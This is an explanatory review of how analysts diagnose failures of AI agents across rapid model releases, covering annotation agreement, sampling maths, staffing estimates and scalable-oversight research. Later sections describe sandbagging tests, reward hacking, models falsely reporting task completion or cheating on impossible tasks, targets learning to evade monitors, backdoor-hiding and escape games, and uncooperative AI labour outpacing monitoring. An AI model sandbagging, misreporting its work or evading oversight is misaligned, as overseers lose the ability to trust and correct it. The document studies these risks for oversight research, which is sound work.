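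Annotators' agreement on the type of failure depends heavily on how the types are defined. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) uses 397 written descriptions of failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, and its taxonomy has 65 types. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of borderline cases and because annotators interpreted the finer distinctions differently. The team then rewrote the definitions and added rules for borderline cases. When a second annotator labelled a sample without seeing the earlier labels, kappa for the type of failure was 0.65 for the descriptions from GitHub and 0.72 for those from papers.

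Li and colleagues also had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, label all the accounts. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.81 for GitHub and 0.72 for papers, so it agreed with the first annotator at least as well as a second person did. The comparison may favour the model, because the team used a language model's suggestions as candidate labels during the coding, and these may have drawn the first annotator towards the model's choices. The second annotator worked without the suggestions.

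Discussion also helps annotators agree. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two annotators classified the output of an interpretability method. They initially agreed on 71% of 21 cases from one benchmark and half of 16 cases from another. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 88%. These samples are small, but the result is consistent with the five rounds that Fei and colleagues needed to settle their taxonomy. The times per trace in *TRAIL* do not include time spent on this kind of preparation.

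Analysts may not have to repeat all the preparation for each new model. Li and colleagues froze their taxonomy and applied it to 69 failures from 12 studies that their first search had not covered, the latest from September 2026. All but one failure fitted an existing type. This suggests that the taxonomy may carry over to new models, although a scheme with 65 types, some deliberately general, can fit almost any failure.

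### Letting a model read first

If two people independently read all 1,794 traces in *Failure as a Process* at half an hour per trace, they would spend about 1,800 hours in total, or most of a working year for one person. That is a lot of work for a university group, though not for a leading AI company. The team decided against it and had two people review labels that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted.

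Kappa between the two people ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. This looks better than most of the results above, but both people started from the same draft. If both accepted a plausible mistake in the draft, their agreement on it would raise kappa.

Later projects have further reduced the share of the work done by people. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, calls unguided reading of failed traces "prohibitively slow", since they average 73 messages and 65,100 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed passages that might contain an error. One person then checked each proposal and could move, relabel or reject it. Because only one person saw each trace, nobody can calculate how well two people would have agreed.

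For *ReCast* (2026), three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) each chose the step they judged to have caused each failure. When at least two of them agreed, their choice became the label. People reviewed only the other 384 of the 1,496 failures, so models alone labelled about three-quarters of the dataset. This saves a lot of work, but the models can make the same mistake. An automated analyst tested against these labels may then score well just because it makes that mistake too.

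Some people who build applications on language models would object to this division of labour. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (July 2025) advises developers to do the first reading, the final check of the categories and the search for root causes themselves. A model may propose groupings once a person has written notes on 30 to 50 traces. In one of the article's examples, a model might file users' complaints of "lag" under "performance issues", and the developer would then overlook a recurring problem with slow responses. How far this advice still applies depends on how well current models diagnose failures. Models did badly on the original versions of *TRAIL* and Who&When.

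People may also need a model's help because they lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, reports that a thorough review of a single transcript can require extensive research and is often feasible only with help from AI. Giving the same reader more hours would not always solve this problem.

### How many traces it takes to rule out a failure

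The number of traces, n, can matter even more than the time each one takes. The earlier figure of about 3/p traces, for a failure that occurs in a fraction p of them, comes from a short calculation. The chance that n randomly chosen traces contain no instance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Someone who reads 100 random traces without seeing a given failure can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 3% of traces.

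| Failure rate to rule out | Traces to read | Hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |

The last row amounts to more than seven years of full-time work. Yet a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks may matter a good deal, since a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce 100 such failures daily.

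The hours in the table are too high for someone looking for one known failure, because checking for it takes less time than diagnosing everything that went wrong. At one minute per trace, the last row falls to 500 hours. A simple program could check even faster if the failure leaves an unmistakable sign, such as a particular error message.

In other respects the table is too optimistic. It assumes that the reader recognises the failure every time, but the disagreements between annotators suggest that readers may miss some. A reader who notices the failure only half the time needs twice as many traces. One instance may also be too few to reveal a failure mode, and for a 95% chance of seeing at least three, n has to be about 6.3/p.

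The 95% also applies to each failure mode separately. If a model has 20 failure modes that each occur in 3% of traces, someone who reads 100 traces should expect to miss one of them. Reading until saturation, as the annotators of *AgentRx* did, is a reasonable check that a taxonomy covers the common failures, but it can't rule out rare ones that the taxonomy misses.

The rule holds only for random samples from the population of interest. Traces from last month's users provide little evidence about a failure that occurs only on requests nobody made that month.

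### A hundred traces every few weeks

Application developers can respond to these numbers by concentrating on failures that happen often. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, which typically lasts two to four weeks, and repeating the analysis whenever developers switch to a new model. Between cycles, it recommends reading another 10 to 20 unusual traces a week, such as those with very long conversations or several retries.

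This works well for common failures, because a failure that occurs in 5% of traces has less than a 1% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. At half an hour per trace, a cycle takes 50 hours, though a developer who knows the application and notes only the first failure in each trace probably needs much less. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently replaced their flagship models about every eight to ten weeks, which leaves time for at least two cycles per model. A small team can therefore learn how a new model usually fails in the team's application well before the next model arrives. The number of people needed to do this for a whole model, rather than one application, has to be calculated separately and depends on how much carries over from the previous model.

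Whether the routine catches a rare failure depends largely on chance. Even reading 400 random traces over four cycles on the same model only rules out failures that occur in more than about 1 in 130 traces. The weekly look at unusual traces helps catch rare failures only if they make a run look unusual. It would tend to miss an agent that finishes in a normal number of steps and reports a made-up success.

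Each team also sees only its own users' requests. A model that thousands of companies use for different purposes may have a failure mode that is common in one application and absent from the others, and the team that finds it has no particular reason to publish it.

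## Comparisons of failures across successive models

The number of analysts needed for a new release depends on carry-over from the old model. Besides the re-examination of WorkBench, several studies compare successive models. The studies below were not designed to measure carry-over, but each gives some evidence of how high it might be.

### Inherited weaknesses and niche topics

Huang and colleagues ran their search program on four OpenAI models and four small models from the French developer Mistral. For each model, the program wrote new questions, starting from four existing benchmarks and concentrating on areas where the model had already made mistakes. It then grouped the wrong answers into clusters by similarity of question and error, each a candidate failure mode.

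| Model | Date | Wrong answers | Failure clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Sep 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | Oct 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Dec 2025 | 57% | 16 |

Huang and colleagues also mapped the errors and linked similar ones across model versions. Some clusters of errors were linked, which suggests that the weakness persisted in later models in a changed form. Others had no links, and in the newer models these tended to concern very specialised subjects. One of GPT-5.2's clusters, for example, was about hyperfine splitting, a detail of a laboratory technique for studying unpaired electrons.

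The study concludes that failures in both the OpenAI and Mistral families contract into "fewer, tighter clusters" as models improve. The Mistral figures don't support this, since the newest model has as many clusters as the oldest. The number of clusters may have fallen at OpenAI partly because the newer model made fewer errors to group. With the study's usual 100 questions per benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have made about 300 errors and GPT-5.2 about 116. Both models average around 20 errors per cluster.

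A more serious difficulty for estimating carry-over is that every model answered different questions. If a cluster found in GPT-3.5 Turbo is missing from GPT-5.2's results, OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, or the program may have searched elsewhere. Finding out would require testing the new model on the questions the old one failed. The OpenAI comparison also spans 33 months and skips many releases, so it provides little evidence about which failures persist from one flagship to the next.

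### Failing sometimes instead of every time

A fairer comparison gives the old and new models the same tasks. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 161 workflow tasks involving services such as email, calendars and customer records. Each model attempted every task three times, and an attempt counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1.

| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | Gap (points) |
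|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 70.8% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.3% | 75.2% | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 60.2% | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.3% | 62.9% | 21.4 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 57.1% | 16.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 83.2% | 65.8% | 17.4 |

All three newer models solved a larger share of tasks at least once and a larger share every time, but the first share grew faster. For Claude, the number of tasks never solved fell from about 31 to 14, the number solved once or twice rose from about 16 to 26, and the number always solved rose by only seven.

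The kind of failure left to analyse has therefore changed. Of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed at least once, it solved about a third on another attempt, compared with about two-thirds for Opus 4.8. The share rose from 39% to 58% for GPT and from 39% to 51% for GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

Some of these changes are small. GLM's gap widened by the equivalent of one task, and three attempts per task give only a rough idea of how reliable a model is. The Claude and GPT comparisons also each skip a release (Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5).

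Intermittent failures make it harder to tell whether an old finding still holds. If the new model fails an old test case in one attempt out of three, an analyst who re-runs the case once has a two-in-three chance of seeing it pass and wrongly concluding that the problem has gone. The analyst would need eight runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

Ye and colleagues also built a failure taxonomy, but it can't show whether the newer models fail for the same reasons. They read 100 failed traces by hand, agreed on eight failure modes, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign one mode to each of 648 combinations of model and task. The most common mode, at 22%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. The combinations cover only the 14 models in the main experiment, not the three newer ones. They also include only tasks that a model failed on all three attempts, which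 leaves out the intermittent failures that account for most of the newer models' errors.

A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor in some respects. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that Claude's resistance to attempts to elicit harmful answers rose in one version and fell in the next, although the tests differed slightly.

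### From crashes to wrong behaviour

Users' complaints offer a view of failures outside benchmarks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, classified 705 failures that people had reported on GitHub before 23 April 2025 while running or fine-tuning open models on their own hardware. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the share of reports about crashes fell from 81.3% to 61.8%. The share about wrong behaviour, such as garbled or endlessly repeated text, rose from 14.0% to 29.4%. Wrong behaviour also became more prominent between Qwen and Qwen2.5, rising from 20.8% to 40.1% of reports. (The Qwen figures need some caution, because the totals given for the two versions add up to 492 reports, and the dataset contains only 449 for the whole Qwen series.)

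These figures are shares of reports, and the total number of reports fell by 68% from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The published percentages are consistent with totals of 107 reports for Llama 2 and 34 for Llama 3. If those totals are right, reports of wrong behaviour fell from 15 to 10, but their share doubled because crash reports fell much faster, from 87 to 21. Even the drop in the total is hard to interpret, because Llama 3 had been available for only a year and Llama 2 for 21 months.

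Most of the reported problems came from the software and settings around the model. Yu and colleagues traced 46% of all failures to the user's computing environment, such as incompatible versions of software libraries, and 25% to mistakes in configuration or use. These two causes account for 58% even of the reports of wrong behaviour, and they were the main causes in all three model families, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. A finding such as "this library version garbles the output" may therefore apply to a new model, even one from a different developer, as long as people run it with the same software, but analysts can learn little from it about the model's own weaknesses.

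### Choosing tests for an unseen model

An old taxonomy could save work on a new model if analysts could use it to decide where to look first. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested this by treating models with known results, one at a time, as if they were new.

Saban started with the results of 18 models on six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four recent models had failed. A program then clustered the questions, mainly by which models failed them, so two questions on unrelated subjects can share a cluster if the same models get both wrong. With all 18 models included, the program found 25 clusters, and GPT-5.4 named each one.

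In the leave-one-model-out test, the program sets one model aside and builds the clusters from the other 17. It uses them to choose a small set of questions, looks up how the excluded model did on that set, and ranks the clusters from the model's weakest to its strongest. Saban compared this ranking with the true one, based on all the model's results, and averaged the agreement over the 18 models. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

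τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of clusters that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.82 means that the two rankings put 91% of pairs in the same order.

| Questions used | Taxonomy built without the target | Taxonomy built with the target | Random questions, taxonomy built without the target |
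|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The most encouraging result is at 50 questions, where a taxonomy built on other models gives a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for random questions and 0.64 for an even spread across the benchmarks. A first look at a new model therefore needs few questions. The advantage disappears with larger samples, and at 500 questions the even spread does slightly better, at 0.85.

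The difference between 0.33 and 0.94 at 10 questions is large, but 10 questions can't cover 25 clusters, so most of the ranking must rest on very little data. The 500-question figures are more informative. About 9% of pairs are in the wrong order when the taxonomy excludes the target model, and about 2% when it includes it. Extra questions don't close this gap, which suggests that categories derived from other models don't fit a new one perfectly. Random questions show the same gap (0.80 against 0.94), so the categories are probably the cause, not the choice of questions.

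The gap may also overstate what analysts lose by using an old taxonomy. When the target model is included, its own passes and failures help define the clusters, which makes its weak clusters easier to tell from its strong ones. To build such a taxonomy for a new model, an analyst would first have to run the model on every question, and would then no longer need to estimate the ranking from a sample.

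It is harder to say how far the result applies to a real successor. The test ignores release dates, so models from 2026 help to predict the failures of models from 2023. Saban notes that the excluded models are in the same capability range as the rest. The test therefore doesn't cover a jump in capability, when an analyst would most want to know whether a taxonomy still works. Saban does not claim that a taxonomy built on small open models would work for a GPT-5-class model.

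The underlying data also look wrong. All four recent models failed the same 453 of 500 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and the same 356 of 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Models of this generation normally pass most of both. Yet all four solved the same 135 of 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test similar to MBPP. A fault in the grading or prompts more likely explains the failures than a real inability to write simple Python. Such a fault would affect each model in the same way, so the taxonomy would appear to carry over between models better than it does.

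### Retesting and discovery

Saban's method can rank a new model's weaknesses only among existing categories, using questions already written. If the new model has a kind of failure that none of the questions can trigger, the method will not find it, even with a tau of 1. Re-running old failure cases, as Iacono recommends for each successor model, has the same limitation.

Retesting known failures takes little effort because the analyst knows what to look for. A program can re-run the cases, often several times each, and a person need only check the doubtful results. However, if the developer trained the new model on published test cases, the model can pass all of them and still fail on similar tasks. To find out whether the failure mode is gone, the analyst has to write some new cases.

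Finding new failure modes requires the slow reading described earlier, even when carry-over is high. Suppose analysts found ten failure modes in the old model and eight of them persist in the new one, so carry-over is 80%. If the new model also has eight failure modes that the old one lacked, retesting the old findings would detect only half of its 16.

In the inequality n × h × (1 − c) ≤ W × T, 80% carry-over reduces the work by 80%, which is right only if the old findings cover 80% of what there is to learn about the new model.

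### How many analysts a release would take

Even so, the inequality can give a rough estimate of staffing. Suppose a team wants to diagnose 1,184 failed traces, the number in *Failure as a Process*, and spends two hours on each, about as long as annotation and checking together took in *TRAIL*. The work would take 2,368 hours. If the next model arrives after seven weeks, as GPT-5.5 did after GPT-5.4, an analyst working 40 hours a week has 280 hours, so the team would need nine analysts to finish in time.

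The last column of the table adds the time needed to check which old findings still hold, assuming that retesting takes a fifth as long as the original diagnosis.

| Carry-over | Hours of new diagnosis | Analysts needed | Analysts needed with retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,368 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 1,184 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 474 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

At 80% carry-over, retesting doubles the number of people the team needs. The retesting time is a guess, but the example shows that the work saved by carry-over shrinks quickly unless checking old findings takes almost no time.

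The number of traces affects staffing just as much. The 1,184 failures came from seven models, or about 169 each. A team that diagnosed only that many for a new model would need 1.2 analysts at zero carry-over, but a team looking for rare failures would need to read many more traces. Staffing also depends on the interval between releases. A team would need about 18 analysts to diagnose 1,184 traces for every flagship from both Anthropic and OpenAI, at their combined median interval of 22.5 days.

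A large company that trains frontier models can hire eight or even 18 people to read traces if it thinks the work is important enough, so at this scale release speed alone does not force it to fall behind on failure analysis.

At $25 an hour, the top of the range that *TRAIL*'s annotators earned, 2,368 hours of work would cost about $59,000. Repeating it every seven weeks would cost about $440,000 a year, excluding management and computing. Few university groups could pay this to follow a single developer's models. The others can still retest old findings and read a smaller sample, but they will miss more of the uncommon failures.

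A team also cannot plan its budget around the lower figures in the table, because it learns the carry-over for a new model only by testing that model. The previous release's figure may not apply, especially if the new model is much more capable or its developer has changed the training method. It makes sense to retest the old findings first and then decide how much new reading to do, but the team needs enough analysts available in case most of those findings no longer hold.

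## Theoretical arguments that analysis can grow with the models

A team could hand more of the work to automated analysts instead of hiring more people for each release. This would keep working only if the analysts improve at least as fast as the models they study. Researchers have given two reasons to expect that they will.

The simpler argument is that each new general-purpose model is also a better analyst. People will need the help because AI progress doesn't enable them to evaluate harder tasks, as the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* points out. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models, which already contribute to building their successors, can help alignment researchers as much. If they can, a team could keep up by using each newly released model as its analyst.

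Steinhardt (2026), in *Oversight Foundation Models*, proposes training specialised models, called oversight assistants, to understand other models and report to people. Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, thinks that off-the-shelf models won't be superhuman at oversight until general models are superhuman, and that people will need the help before then. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a model can be good at a task and still be bad at helping a person check the work.

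If each new general model diagnosed failures no better than the last, the simpler claim would be wrong, but Steinhardt's could still be right.

### Finding a failure and checking it

Steinhardt's proposal needs a lot of training data. Models have improved fastest where data is plentiful, as in programming and mathematics, and Steinhardt argues that oversight can resemble these fields because failures are hard to find but fairly easy to check. Finding out whether a coding assistant ever inserts malicious code may take a huge number of requests, but once one produces such code, a competent programmer can confirm it by reading the result.

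The check can therefore serve as a training signal. The analyst proposes a request, the target model answers, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer shows the behaviour. If it does, the analyst receives a reward. This process can be repeated many times without human labels, and Transluce has trained several analysts this way.

Finding a failure can take far more effort than confirming it. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, a person may have to read 30,000 random traces to find a case, but only one to confirm it. However, a confirmed case shows only that the failure can happen, not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

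Models also produce plenty of data to analyze. A single collection of traces can contain 400 million tokens, which would take a person about 20,000 hours to read. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 2.3 million neurons, and researchers can record their activity on any text.

### What happened, what could happen and why

Steinhardt sorts oversight tasks by the question an analyst has to answer. "What happened?" concerns existing records, such as which traces in a collection show the model flattering its user. A person can check each example the analyst cites, but it is harder to check that the analyst left nothing out. Steinhardt suggests comparing rival summaries to find omissions, though this works only if at least one summary includes what another missed.

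"What could happen?" requires a search for inputs that nobody has tried yet, as in the malicious code example. "Why did it happen?" requires an experiment, such as one to find out whether a model's answer depended on the reasoning it wrote out first. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* suggests replacing that reasoning with a plausible version that leads to a different answer. If the model still gives its original answer, the written reasoning probably didn't determine it. This resembles the test for a decisive error.

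All three questions can be asked about a model's outputs, its internal activity or its training data. Steinhardt's best evidence for specialised training concerns internal activity. Transluce fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters to describe which inputs activate a given neuron, and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's real activity. The small model did better than GPT-4, which was probably at least ten times larger, so specialised training can make up for a lack of general ability on one narrow task. But general models are trained much less on describing neurons than on reading code and logs, so a specialised model may have a smaller advantage at diagnosing failures from agents' traces.

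### Experiments written as programs

Transluce's plan for a general oversight assistant is to express each question as a short computer program. One example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The program prompts a model to write 20 tasks that fit a description, such as "moderate-difficulty coding tasks". It gives the target model each task twice, once labeled as a safety evaluation and once unlabeled. An LLM judge rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If replies to the unlabeled tasks score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the program reports sandbagging. The analyst has to work out which descriptions will produce that result, and anyone can check the answer by running the program.

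Transluce aims for about 100,000 programs, many adapted from published experiments, with about 10,000 inputs each. This would give a billion training examples. Every answer comes from running the code, so Transluce argues that the training data can never be "wrong".

That is true of what the program outputs, but the program may not measure what its name suggests. A model that sees a safety label might answer more cautiously and lose points for its caution, without hiding any ability. Descriptions with no real effect can also pass the 1.5-point threshold by chance. If the difference between the two replies to a task has a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over 20 tasks has a standard error of about 0.67. An analyst that tried 1,000 such descriptions would then find about 13 that pass. Running the program again on new tasks would expose most of these. To catch programs that measure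 the wrong thing, Transluce plans to have people rate how well each program captures the original question.

Fast releases may also remain a problem under this plan. The training examples are experiments on one target model, so a successor needs new ones, and how many it needs depends on how much carries over from the earlier model. Some of the experiments also require access to the target's internal activity, or permission to fine-tune it. A developer has that access to its own models, but outsiders generally have it only for open ones. An independent institute studying a closed frontier model could use only the parts of the plan that rely on prompts and replies.

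Transluce has predicted how its analyst should improve as training grows, which makes the plan easier to test. With about 10,000 examples of a single kind of task, the analyst should improve steadily on easy cases. With about 100 kinds of task, training on all of them should help with each one. With one to ten million examples, the analyst should beat reasonable baselines without further training on the specific task. If training on many kinds of task did not help with individual ones, there would be little reason to expect a general oversight assistant to work.

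By September 2026, Steinhardt had reported initial results from assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The plan's estimate for strong general abilities was about 100 billion. Steinhardt had also hoped that specialised analysts could be much smaller than frontier models, so that groups without a frontier developer's budget could do good safety work. An assistant with over a trillion parameters does not fit that hope well, though the smaller ones may be good enough.

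### Failures that are hard to check

Some failures are hard to check even after an analyst has found them. A reward hack, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, can be subtle enough to fool expert programmers. When a model does mediocre work on a safety research project, the work alone may not reveal whether the model was holding back.

Steinhardt replies that complicated properties should reduce to simpler ones that people or programs can check. To find out whether an agent concealed a reward hack, for example, an analyst could ask whether the agent noticed a flaw in the test, whether its solution relied on the flaw, and whether its final report mentioned it.

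In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this always works. They consider a future in which AI agents do most alignment research and people rely on it to decide whether the next model is safe to deploy. Some of the smaller questions in that decision will still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a model trained to misbehave reveals about one that was not. Experts may disagree about this however finely they divide the problem. Combining the answers is also difficult when they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

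Steinhardt's reply is therefore more convincing for analyzing a failed coding task than for judging a model's intentions. It would gain support if non-experts using an automated analyst reached the same conclusions as experts on questions the non-experts could not judge alone. Bowkis and colleagues propose this kind of test.

### Errors that reviewers miss

An analyst rewarded by a judge may learn to produce what the judge scores highly instead of finding real failures. Steinhardt replied that the neuron descriptions are scored against real neuron activity, not by a judge's rating. This protection is incomplete because a language model turns each description into a prediction, and a description can be worded to suit that model. Steinhardt thinks this probably happens to some extent, but checked some examples by hand and found that the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better.

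The search for bad behaviour does rely on an LLM judge. Transluce's plan has two safeguards. The analyst practises against a cheap judge, and a more expensive judge that it has not practised against scores its final answer. The reward also depends on more than the judge. Let x be a prompt, y the target's reply and Q the analyst's proposed distribution of prompts and replies. The reward is the average, over pairs drawn from Q, of

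log P₀(x) + log P(y | x) − log Q(x, y) + λJ(x, y)

P₀(x) is how likely the prompt x is in ordinary text, and P(y | x) is how likely the target is to reply with y. These terms penalise strange prompts and replies the target would rarely give. The term with Q rewards variety, so the analyst can't just repeat one success. J is 1 if the judge detects the behaviour and 0 if not, and λ sets how much the verdict counts. An analyst that exploits the judge with gibberish would gain on the last term but lose much of that gain on the first. A natural-looking prompt that exploits a mistake shared by both judges would still earn the full reward.

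Bowkis and colleagues make a more general version of this objection. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers don't look. Suppose an analyst makes 50 obvious mistakes, of which a reviewer catches 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which the reviewer catches 10%. If training eliminates all the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, the reviewer catches 5 instead of 50, which looks like a 90% improvement, but the number of undetected mistakes falls only from 50 to 45.

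They also expect models' mistakes to be more correlated than people's, because copies of a model share their weights and different models share much of their training data. In one of their examples, ten papers by AI agents each conclude that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten depend on the same untested theory of how models behave, they provide much less evidence than ten independent studies would.

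Majority votes among models, such as those behind *ReCast*'s labels, have the same weakness. If each of three models is wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model.

Current models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing a task in 29% of samples. But they concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch, so these figures are not yet evidence that errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them.

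The argument also applies less to ordinary failures. If an analyst wrongly concludes that a model handles calendars well, users will soon complain, and somebody can correct the diagnosis. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases where waiting for such feedback could be catastrophic. They suggest having one team prompt a model to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If reviewers caught errors in models' analyses as often as in people's, and models from different developers rarely made the same mistakes, the argument would be much weaker.

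### Targets that learn to evade

So far the target model has played no active part, but that could change if its developer uses an analyst's findings in training. If the developer penalises everything the analyst flags, the target may stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the analyst does not notice. The analyst would report the same improvement in both cases.

Steinhardt largely accepts this objection, and suggests tracing bad behaviour to the training data that caused it instead of penalising the behaviour. A developer could also keep the analyst out of training and use it only for audits. This would give the target less opportunity to learn how to fool the analyst, but would also make the analyst less useful. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, take the riskier course of using a lie detector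 in training, where it picks out suspicious responses during data labelling. Steinhardt hopes that a sufficiently powerful overseer would catch a target that deliberately deceives it, but whether overseers can stay powerful enough is in dispute.

### How much a gap in skill matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this contest mathematically. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary, and give each player an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

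p = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

where O is the overseer's rating and A the adversary's. Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins one time in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings are specific to one game. Engels and colleagues assume that a player's rating depends on its general ability, which they measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies. They assume the rating is flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line until the player has mastered the game, and is then flat again. The slope of the line shows how much a gain in general ability raises the rating.

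An overseer that gains general ability as fast as its adversary can still fall behind, because the slopes determine whether oversight gets easier or harder as both improve. Suppose the two start out level and each gains 100 points of general ability in each of four releases. If the adversary's slope is 1 and the overseer's is 0.5, the adversary ends up 200 points ahead in the game, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the slopes are reversed, it rises to 76%.

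Engels and colleagues measured the slopes in four games. The overseer's slope was steeper in Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer; Debate, where a judge chooses between two debaters; and Wargames, where a simulated AI tries to escape from a company. The adversary's was steeper in Backdoor Code, where one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the code. Stronger adversaries were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one.

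These slopes are encouraging for a team that can use an analyst about as capable as its target, but a team that trusts only a weaker model has much worse prospects. Engels and colleagues estimate that with a gap of 400 points in general ability, the success rate is 9.4% in Wargames, 10.0% in Backdoor Code, 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in Debate. Even the Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

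Those estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets a stronger one still. The benefit of a chain is limited because every step has to succeed. In a game where both slopes are 1 and the overseer beats an equally capable adversary 76% of the time, the formula gives it a 15% chance against an adversary 500 points more capable. Dividing the gap into two equal steps gives a 43% chance of success at each step and 18% overall. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 16%.

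The games are a poor guide to most failure analysis, because the adversaries had instructions to win. A model that miscounts the items in a list is not trying to hide the mistake. The results are more relevant to deliberate deception, although a model prompted to deceive may behave differently from one that deceives unprompted.

Engels and colleagues also assume that skill at oversight follows from general ability. This already fails in one version of Debate, played with yes-or-no reading questions, where general ability made little difference to either side. Steinhardt hopes to build a specialised analyst that reliably oversees much more capable models, which would be stronger evidence against the assumption.

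### A race between monitoring and evasion

The players' abilities are fixed in these games, but real AI systems increasingly help to build both their successors and the tools that monitor them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has modelled the resulting feedback. Its model divides the AI labour used to develop new AI into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Uncooperative labour makes future systems harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative themselves.

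The share of misbehaviour within reach of monitoring is

m / (m + e)

where m is the accumulated stock of monitoring tools and e is the stock of ways for misbehaviour to escape them. People and cooperative AI add to m. Uncooperative AI adds to e, but so does growth in automation, since new and more complex systems can fail in ways that existing tools don't cover. Monitoring can therefore fall behind even if no model tries to evade it.

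EleutherAI's central estimate is that monitoring currently covers half of all misbehaviour and that developers have fixed a little over half of that, or 28% of the total. In its model, uncooperative labour starts at 5% of all AI labour and eventually settles at about 25%, well above EleutherAI's 10% threshold for high risk. Roughly tripling the monitoring effort or fixing known problems about six times faster would keep the share below 10%. Without extra monitoring, however, even extremely fast fixing would leave it at about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems that someone has found.

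The 25% figure deserves little weight. EleutherAI assumes that a unit of uncooperative labour is twice as good at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring, and acknowledges that it has no strong reason for that number. It also assumes that all misbehaviour spreads to later models, which is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, uncooperative labour ends up at about 1.5%.

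One of the model's inputs is EleutherAI's estimate, from Anthropic's published results on a fixed set of audits, that the score for known kinds of misbehaviour halves in about four months. At that rate, about two-thirds of the measured misbehaviour would remain after 71.5 days, the median interval between Anthropic's flagships. This is only a rough hint about carry-over, because the score reflects how bad a judge finds the behaviour and does not count the earlier findings that still hold.

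If the model is right, newer audits will also find more misbehaviour in the same older AI model. Anthropic's results tend to show this, but each new set used a different judge model, and a stricter judge would also find more. A better test is whether the amount found eventually levels off, as EleutherAI expects when the audits are limited to situations typical of the older model's time. If current policies continue, observed misbehaviour should also start to rise as AI takes over more of the development work. A steady decline would count against the central forecast, but it would not rule out an unfavourable path, because for every favourable path in EleutherAI's simulations there is an unfavourable one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the favourable path's.

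### Evidence that may disappear

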